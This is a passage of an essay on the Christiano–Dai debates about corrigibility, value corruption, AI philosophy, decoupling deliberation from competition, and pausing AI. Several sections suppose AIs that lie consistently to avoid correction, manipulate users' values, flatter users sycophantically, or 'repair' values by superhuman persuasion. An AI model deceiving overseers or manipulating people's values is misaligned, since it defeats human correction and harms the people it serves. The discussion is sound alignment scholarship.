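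Christiano replied that recognizing the stakes is much easier than finding the answer. Working out which deals are good might take incredible sophistication, he argued, but simple arguments about irreversibility and resources are enough to show that a deal constraining all your future behaviour is very important. He thought acausal trade, a kind of bargain between agents who can't communicate, might be an exception if the opportunity disappeared once the AI became too powerful. He thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was implausibly dumb in some ways, worse than the machine learning systems of 2018 at predicting which decisions people would consider potentially catastrophic.

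Dai asked why this was implausible. Nobody knew whether meta-execution could learn everything, and it might improve much faster in some areas than in others. The scheme relies on both meta-execution and machine learning, so a weakness in either would carry over to the resulting AI.

Language models have made Christiano's answer to Zhu more convincing, because they learn from human writing and readily recognize that a permanent, binding agreement is serious. But Dai made another objection to Shah later that year. Whether an action is irreversible in the sense that matters depends on what is valuable. If Dai were a negative utilitarian, someone who cares only about reducing suffering, perhaps he ought to spend all his money on preventing technological progress that leads to space colonization. Spending it on anything else would then be an irreversible, high-impact mistake. An AI can avoid whatever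 looks disastrous on any plausible view if it is only slightly unsure about values, but if it is very unsure, almost every action will look disastrous on some view.

Recognizing the stakes also doesn't help much when the AI has to act anyway. In the consciousness case, the AI already knows it is uncertain and takes the risk because of competition. Christiano could say that people would take the same risk, and his definition is consistent on this point, but the outcome is just as bad.

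Christiano thought subtle, well-meant catastrophes would be rare. The ones he could picture were mostly like accidentally starting a nuclear war, where thinking like a human wouldn't help the AI much. But he acknowledged that good intentions aren't enough. To argue that an aligned AI avoids catastrophe, you have to assume it can notice certain things, such as that a plan gets a high reward because it kills someone, and that killing people is bad or at least risky enough to ask about. He expected researchers to be able to test some of these assumptions by experiment. So both he and Dai think an AI needs some moral competence to be safe, but Dai thinks it needs much more and is less confident that it will get it.

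### Do the errors get corrected?

Christiano planned to make an AI reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, find out whether and in what sense this creates a "basin of attraction" around desirable outcomes, and then make the AI competent enough to be inside the basin. He didn't expect the AI to be right from the start, and he thought the bank hack wouldn't be nearly severe enough to push it out of the basin.

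Christiano explained how the correction might work in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post about the limits of corrigibility. Suppose his AI is having a pleasant conversation with him in order to get him to value X. He asks what it is trying to achieve, and it tells him. He replies that it must have misunderstood, because he doesn't want it to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse, and the AI changes its behaviour. To avoid being corrected, the AI would have to lie, then keep its other answers consistent with the lie as he questioned it further. A series of such tests could show whether the AI was corrigible or was elaborately deceiving him.

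Armstrong thought that this relied heavily on the AI's answers, and that it's easy to mislead people with true statements. In his post, a valet helps an ageing billionaire write a will and can change the outcome just by choosing which family photos to put on top. If the billionaire asked an AI in this position what it was trying to achieve, it could truthfully answer that it was helping him write his will to the best of his abilities.

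In Dai's counterexample, the AI doesn't intend to manipulate Christiano. It tells him openly that he probably should value X and offers to go through the main arguments on both sides. It is fully honest, but it gives too much weight to some types of argument, and its efforts to present them clearly also make them very convincing. Christiano asks questions, gets honest answers, notices nothing wrong and ends up with a mistaken value. If the AI is supposed to be corrigible to Christiano as he was before the conversation, nothing pushes it back toward what he believed then. If it is supposed to be corrigible to him as he is afterward, there may still be a basin of attraction, but the AI has moved it.

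Christiano said that the AI had to be corrigible to the current user, and agreed that the basin of attraction could move. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in the way they want, leaving them no worse off than if they had reflected normally. Dai worried that even small errors about this could compound. He added that many people have little idea how they want their values to change, and that in their case the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the change. Christiano said he wasn't hoping for an AI that eliminates moral error. Dai replied that he wasn't asking for that, but for an AI as competent in morality and philosophy as in science and persuasion.

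Dai is right that the basin gives no protection against this kind of mistake, because correction starts when somebody notices an error, and here the user and the AI share it. Christiano accepted that these questions are separate from corrigibility and worth listing explicitly, but he gave them significantly lower priority. He saw them as part of a broader problem, though, that he considered especially important: AI may have a greater advantage over humans at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it.

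### Could a corrigible AI help with the philosophy?

Few subjects have slower feedback than philosophy. Shah, rather than Christiano, argued that a corrigible AI could help with it anyway, in his 2019 exchange with Dai about the argument from philosophical difficulty. He pointed out that philosophy has always progressed more slowly than technology. Dai needed the stronger claim that AI would make the gap between them grow faster than it otherwise would. Shah wasn't convinced, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve, and because there is a lot of philosophical writing online for it to learn from. He warned that some of these intuitions were extremely fragile and probably wrong.

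Dai guessed that there was at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing as philosophical writing, and that science and engineering also have experimental checks, which philosophy lacks. He also argued that AI developers may neglect philosophical ability, as the economy already does, because the market pays more for technical ability. Shah agreed that it was risky to count on AI picking up philosophy by accident. But if an AI has to work through human reasoning, as in amplification, he thought the shortage of philosophical data was a reason to be pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy, and not necessarily a reason to expect technology to get further ahead of philosophy.

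Shah was at least partly right, since language models have picked up some philosophical ability from general training. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog rates the models' answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of PhD students. This doesn't answer Dai's question about how anyone would know whether an AI was helping or leading people astray.

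Dai was still asking this question in a June 2026 interview with Forethought, where he and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, Dai says that even defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. Judging from fields like metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, he thinks solving it may take at least several decades.

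Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and gives maybe 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution didn't select humans for philosophy, but they still know things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe didn't appear five minutes ago already looking old. Whatever makes this possible could plausibly be built into an AI. This comparison is a good reason to think AIs could do philosophy, but a weaker reason to trust any particular AI, because human philosophers have the same faculties and still disagree about most of the hard questions. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, without correcting the mistaken beliefs it started with.

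The post describes two ways to check an AI's philosophy. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train a better AI, which grades the next one, and so on. This depends on graders being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Like iterated amplification, it has no check outside the graders' own judgment. In another Forethought episode from 2026, Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

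Human graders may also be an unsteady starting point. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymized philosophical answers and interviewed them about AI. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. Perhaps they were changing their criteria to keep AI from meeting them, or perhaps they had learned to tell fluent argument from insight. Either way, their standard changed during the study, although 16 people is a small sample.

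The second proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to test how AIs reason on subjects where people can check the answers. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask those AIs the philosophical questions. This responds more directly to Dai, because it gives people some evidence about an AI's reasoning besides how persuasive it sounds. But the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics, and an AI could forecast elections accurately while starting from the wrong moral intuitions. Agreement among the AIs would be reassuring only to the extent that they hadn't all learned the same mistakes from the same human writing.

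*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) presents a working prototype of a tool for AI philosophy, called Pensatura, which Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. Pensatura records each argument's premises, how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and any objections, so that later inquiries can challenge or extend the work. When an argument has a formal version, Pensatura also uses the proof checker Lean to verify that the conclusion follows from the premises. This would catch some bad philosophy, but Lean can't verify that a moral premise is true.

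The amount of philosophy to check is likely to grow. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research and notes that journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. If arguments become quick to produce but remain slow to judge, more AI philosophy won't necessarily mean more progress.

Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. If he is right, an AI that is unsure can still ask its user, as Christiano hoped it would, but the user's answer will sometimes be no better than the AI's own. Carlsmith doesn't think people need AIs they could trust to be dictators of the universe, but unlike Christiano, he discusses the ability to do philosophy as part of the work of alignment.

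## Can questions about values be left to later human deliberation?

When neither an AI nor its user can answer a moral question, it is natural to wait until somebody can, but waiting is risky while rivals are getting ahead. Christiano tried to deal with this problem in his May 2021 post "Decoupling deliberation from competition".

Christiano uses "deliberation" to cover talking to other people and resolving disagreements as well as thinking alone. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. He expects competition to speed up over the next hundred years as AI systems compete on people's behalf, and fears it will derail deliberation.

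Alice and Bob, the rivals in Christiano's examples, could agree to stop competing until they know what they want. They would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, because either could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano doesn't rule this out, but he wants a stopgap in which Alice and Bob each delegate the competing to an aligned AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its user safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob think, and once they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have built up. If the AIs protect Alice and Bob well enough, their conclusions won't depend much on the competition.

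He imagines the deliberation as fairly ordinary. He expects explosive economic growth within 50 to 100 years, and possibly much sooner, but thinks many people alive today will go on living recognizable lives. They might be able to make themselves much smarter right away, but he wants them to do it slowly, because the moral change that people know and trust comes from many of them talking, raising children and gradually adjusting their norms. This resembles a long reflection, except that nobody has to stop technological progress first.

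### Can people keep their influence while they think?

The plan fails if people who put off deciding what they want lose their influence in the meantime. It therefore depends on what Christiano, in 2019, called the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the distant future, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence, which they could later use for whatever they choose. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used.

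Dai saw a tension between keeping up with unaligned AI and staying corrigible. An unaligned AI plans directly for its own long-term goal, while a corrigible AI follows its user's short-term preferences, including mistaken ones. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that it is taking better positions, but you can't stop it unless you let your own program choose every move and play to win.

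Christiano replied that he had in mind something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than a preference as specific as wanting to start a car company. An AI with this instruction can plan as well as its unaligned rival. Even if it understood nothing else about its user, he argued, it should do at least as well as it would by looking for a strategy that serves many different long-term goals. The user therefore leaves the strategy to the AI but still decides how to use the influence it gains.

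This deals with the chess example but requires more of the AI. Users can be wrong about whether they are in control, so Christiano said that "in control" has to be defined by what they would judge on reflection. Dai pointed out that the AI then has to learn both that its user wants it to be corrigible and how that user would reflect. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and thought this was where the approach was most likely to fail.

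Some values may also compete better than others. Christiano accepted that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. In a later talk, Carlsmith argued that even if people solve alignment, values such as beauty and the prevention of suffering may lose to "locust-like" values of growth and power for their own sake. People with good values could try to match the locusts by expanding first and using their resources for what they care about later. But that only works if the competition eventually ends, because otherwise they have to keep putting it off.

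Dai also noticed that he and Christiano had sometimes used "strategy-stealing assumption" for the stronger claim that people can keep their influence and that the outcome will then be acceptable. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends on what people decide to do with that influence.

### How competition gets back in

Christiano doesn't expect to separate deliberation from competition completely, mainly because persuasion is part of both. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other and settle their differences. But each can also mislead the other when they talk, and each has a reason to get smarter quickly to become better at it, even if both would rather go slowly. They could agree not to manipulate each other, or they could separate and deliberate alone for a long time. But after a long separation, neither could be sure that the other hadn't become hostile. Christiano doesn't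 think intent alignment solves this problem, and he isn't sure that anything solves it cleanly. He credits Dai's comments and their conversations with largely inspiring this part of the post.

Competition also takes resources away from people who reason badly. Christiano gives the example of a community whose members make constant factual errors and reach insane conclusions about how to use their resources. Normally, people with more accurate views would outcompete them. If everyone's share is secure, the community keeps its resources, and others can only wait for its members to reason better. He finds this a bit scary, but on balance he still favours decoupling. He would like to keep some safe forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. This would penalize a country that couldn't feed its people, but it wouldn't do much about moral error, because a country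 that was wrong about which beings matter could still be very pleasant for its citizens.

Bargaining is a further difficulty. Before they know who will become more powerful, Alice and Bob might both want to promise to treat each other with respect. But they talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, so one of them may be far ahead before they agree. That person then has less reason to make the promise. Christiano suggests that they could avoid finding out who is winning until they reach an agreement, or that the winner could later simulate what the loser would have done in the same position. He calls these ideas pretty weird, but he worries less about bargaining than about persuasion.

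### How values could change in the meantime

Christiano's plan also assumes that people's values will still be in good condition when they eventually think about them. Dai had questioned this assumption in "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (December 2018).

The first problem is that well-meaning AIs may corrupt human values by accident. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and some inputs, known as adversarial examples, make them fail badly. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. AIs could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up and their values give essentially random answers. They could offer pleasures that some part of a person can't resist, like much stronger versions of social media. While trying to find out what someone most wants, an AI might in effect search for inputs on which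 that person's judgment fails. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because its user asked for arguments.

The second problem is deliberate manipulation by other people's AIs. An AI can easily learn to manipulate, because it can check whether the target has adopted the new values. Defending against manipulation is harder, because the defender has to distinguish it from useful information. People who are sure of their values can have their AIs block every message that might change those values. Dai can't do that, because he thinks he still has a lot to learn about morality. The people most open to moral progress are therefore also the easiest to manipulate.

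Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can also reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions have gone wrong. This ability has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning can fail together, as they do in motivated thinking, and he suggested cults and Nazism as examples of people exploiting such failures in others. He didn't expect explicit reasoning to protect people against a much stronger manipulator. Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He described the remaining disagreement as a mild, quantitative one about which problems are most worth working on.

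More recently, Dai has pointed to reports of "AI psychosis" and sycophancy, in which chatbots persuade people that their own bad ideas are good. These reports fit his first problem well, since nobody has to intend the harm. They don't show how common this harm is or how long it lasts.

### When asking the user is itself dangerous

Dai thinks an AI that is unsure what its user wants may do damage by asking. He suggested thinking of the human as a badly designed AI that has no clear idea of its own values and has passed safety tests only on a narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful AI shouldn't ask such a mind about whatever action the AI is considering. It would have to find smaller questions that the person can safely handle, then work out what the person would have said about the real choice. An AI that is bad at this might corrupt its user, while one that is too cautious to ask might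 do nothing or make many poor decisions that merely look safe.

Shah suggested gradually expanding what AIs do, so that people have time to work out what they want. An AI could also put off a potentially corrupting question until it had helped people develop a theory of value corruption. Dai worried that cautious AIs would lose ground to less cautious ones.

This is a problem for decoupling, because the AIs are supposed to compete at full speed while their users think slowly. If a rival offers a complicated deal, the AI has to ask its user, guess, or miss the opportunity. A commenter on the 2021 post similarly argued that in a strange enough situation, the operator's intent may not be well defined, and that clarifying it takes more deliberation, which decoupling was meant to keep separate from competition. The commenter expected users to become overwhelmed quickly unless something limited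 the competition.

Dai proposed a remedy he called a hybrid approach, in which the AI follows what it infers idealized humans would say. The AI would then still have a standard to follow if its user's values went wrong, and it might later repair those values through superhuman persuasion. Christiano's plan isn't necessarily incompatible with this. He said an AI could be corrigible to an idealized person, or to someone in a safe environment, and that he thought iterated amplification could produce such an AI.

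A user might not be able to tell whether an AI is repairing their values or manipulating them, and if the idealization is wrong, there may be no difference. Christiano noted that any particular process of reflection could fail, for example if the reflective version of a person turned out to be selfish and opposed to the actual person. Shah thought people could develop the hybrid approach later with a corrigible AI's help. Dai wanted to start early because any corruption before the switch would probably last.

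### A fifth of the future's value, or more than half?

Dai began his comments on the 2021 post by asking whether human deliberation had progressed this far only because of competition. Today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment. They spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match European living standards. He suspected that societies would backslide or drift without that pressure.

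Dai suggested that people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves, so standards of reasoning can change at random, like fashions in clothing. In the past, some groups happened on standards that worked unusually well and then outcompeted the others. If competition stops, it isn't clear what would correct later drift. New technology can also disrupt standards unintentionally, and Dai thought cable news and social media had done so recently.

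Wei Dai asked Christiano how much of the future's potential value would be lost because people deliberate badly, and said his own answer was "easily >50%". Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to hard ones. He thought competition might halve the easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones.

If the best achievable future is worth 100, Christiano expects to keep 80, and Dai expects to keep less than 50. Christiano estimates that competition to discipline people would cut the loss from easy failures from 10 to 5, raising his total to 85. On his figures, giving up that discipline makes sense if competition would otherwise do more than about 5 points of damage. If everyone had an equal share of resources and either used it well or wasted it, Christiano's estimate would mean that one person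 in five went permanently wrong, while Dai's would mean that most people did. Both men's figures are guesses, not derived from a model.

Christiano considered bad deliberation about as important as AI alignment, even on his own lower estimate. He guessed that it received a tenth to a hundredth as much investment. Together, these made a strong initial case for working on it, in his view, though he would still give it less priority than Dai would. Dai thought almost nobody was studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, or how to get good standards of reasoning widely adopted. He said that if people solved those problems, they might not need to solve metaphilosophy to avoid most of the loss.

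### What would make people "snap out of it"?

Christiano said he didn't see much evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He thought violence or insecure property was essential to many scenarios with a lot of backsliding, and that a successful decoupling would remove both. Dai replied that nobody can observe the far future, but that he could already see severe backsliding. In local policy discussions, people had begun to judge arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him were sure that hacked voting machines had stolen the 2020 US presidential election, and he couldn't talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had trusted with a large part of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine.

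These examples show that apparently sensible people can adopt bad beliefs and resist correction by someone they know. But the examples cover only a few years, so they don't show that the beliefs are permanent. They also come from a highly competitive world, so competition isn't a reliable safeguard, as Christiano had said in his post.

Dai inferred from Christiano's low numbers that he expected almost everyone to give up their bad ideas eventually, and asked what mechanism would make that happen. He got no answer in the thread. Observation is an obvious mechanism for some beliefs, since someone who expects a vaccine to kill a friend can see that the friend is still alive. But observation can't disprove a mistaken belief about what is valuable in the same way, and if an AI also shields people from the practical consequences of their mistakes, they have even less reason to reconsider. Security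 might make people less fearful and more willing to change their minds, as Christiano hopes, but they would still need a way to work out which beliefs to change.

Christiano had put a harder version of the question to Alex Zhu in 2018, in response to Zhu's story about a corrigible superintelligence. In the story, the AI saves the world, and most people move into a virtual world, where they choose to spend eternity in bliss. The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks the AI to help suffering wild animals. The AI admits that the others would have cared about the animals if they had thought about it, but they never did and now don't want to be disturbed. Christiano asked why people with far more time to think, greater intelligence and more shared knowledge would decide so much worse than people do today.

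Zhu's story suggests that people had time to deliberate but didn't use it. Christiano summed up Zhu's position as saying that people keep thinking only because technology can't yet give them everything they want in the short term, and Zhu accepted this. Christiano objected that one could tell the same story about a civilization that never built AI, and Zhu largely agreed. Christiano said AI might add to the problem by speeding up other kinds of progress more than deliberation, but he saw this as separate from alignment. A commenter asked what would happen if the alignment method itself, such as iterated amplification, caused the imbalance. People would then have to solve both problems together.

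Christiano's greatest worry about the first 10% was lock-in, where people make a suboptimal view permanent before they have finished thinking. He called it one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He was inclined to restrict some binding commitments that AI would make possible, and accepted that this was paternalistic. He thought totalitarianism accounted for only a small part of the risk, and wasn't sure whether a totalitarian society would be better or worse in this respect than a global democracy.

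Such restrictions would help with someone who orders an AI to enforce their current religion forever, but not with the people in Zhu's story, who made no binding commitment and stopped listening. They might also interfere with decoupling, which could require binding promises to respect property and never go to war. Christiano discussed promises of this kind when a commenter asked about space colonization. He doubted that people could negotiate a good division of space directly, but thought they might agree on a process for deciding later. That would commit people to a procedure without committing them to a conclusion, and this distinction may be the most useful one for deciding which commitments to allow.

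In the same discussion he estimated that each year of delay in colonizing space reduces the future's value by about a billionth. At that rate, waiting ten million years would reduce it by 1%, far less than even his own estimate of the loss from bad deliberation. So the main obstacle is getting everyone to wait. Christiano expected strong global coordination before colonization, but he wasn't sure it would last long enough for biological humans to deliberate. He had pictured ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, and conceded that this might not be realistic.

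### Dai's case for pausing first

The argument has continued under other names. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill argued against aiming for one particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make undetected errors permanent. He and others have discussed "viatopia", a society that hasn't settled on a final goal but is well placed to find a good one. Suggestions for building one include helping people reflect on their values and organizing public debate so that better arguments win over time.

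Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most of them lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He also thinks morality is largely a status game. People rarely discuss this because admitting it about their own views lowers their status, and he suspects that no technical or philosophical advance will change that. To him, a solution seems to need at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone eventually accepts it. This is stricter than his standard in 2021, when he thought good agreements and widely shared standards of reasoning might be enough. Decoupling, by contrast, would let people who never agree keep their own shares.

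Dai seems to have become more pessimistic about the future too. MacAskill now expects that if humanity survives, the future will be worth only 5% to 10% of what it could be. Dai says he is similarly pessimistic but reluctant to give a number. MacAskill's estimate isn't directly comparable with Dai's 2021 figure, because it includes losses from causes other than bad deliberation.

Dai now prefers to pause AI development. This is less demanding than a halt to all competition, which Christiano thought too uncertain to rely on in 2021. One person replied that a pause might do ten times as much good if it came later, when AI is capable enough to help with these problems. Dai answered that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would set a precedent and let people make the next AIs better at philosophy and strategy. Otherwise, he fears, the AIs available during a later pause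 will be much better at science and at manipulating people than at the questions the pause was meant to settle. But he has also noted that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results.

Dai thinks the pause may have to last for decades. A commenter replied that nobody will manage more than a "speed bump". The commenter has thought since the early 1990s that a pause long enough to be useful is infeasible.
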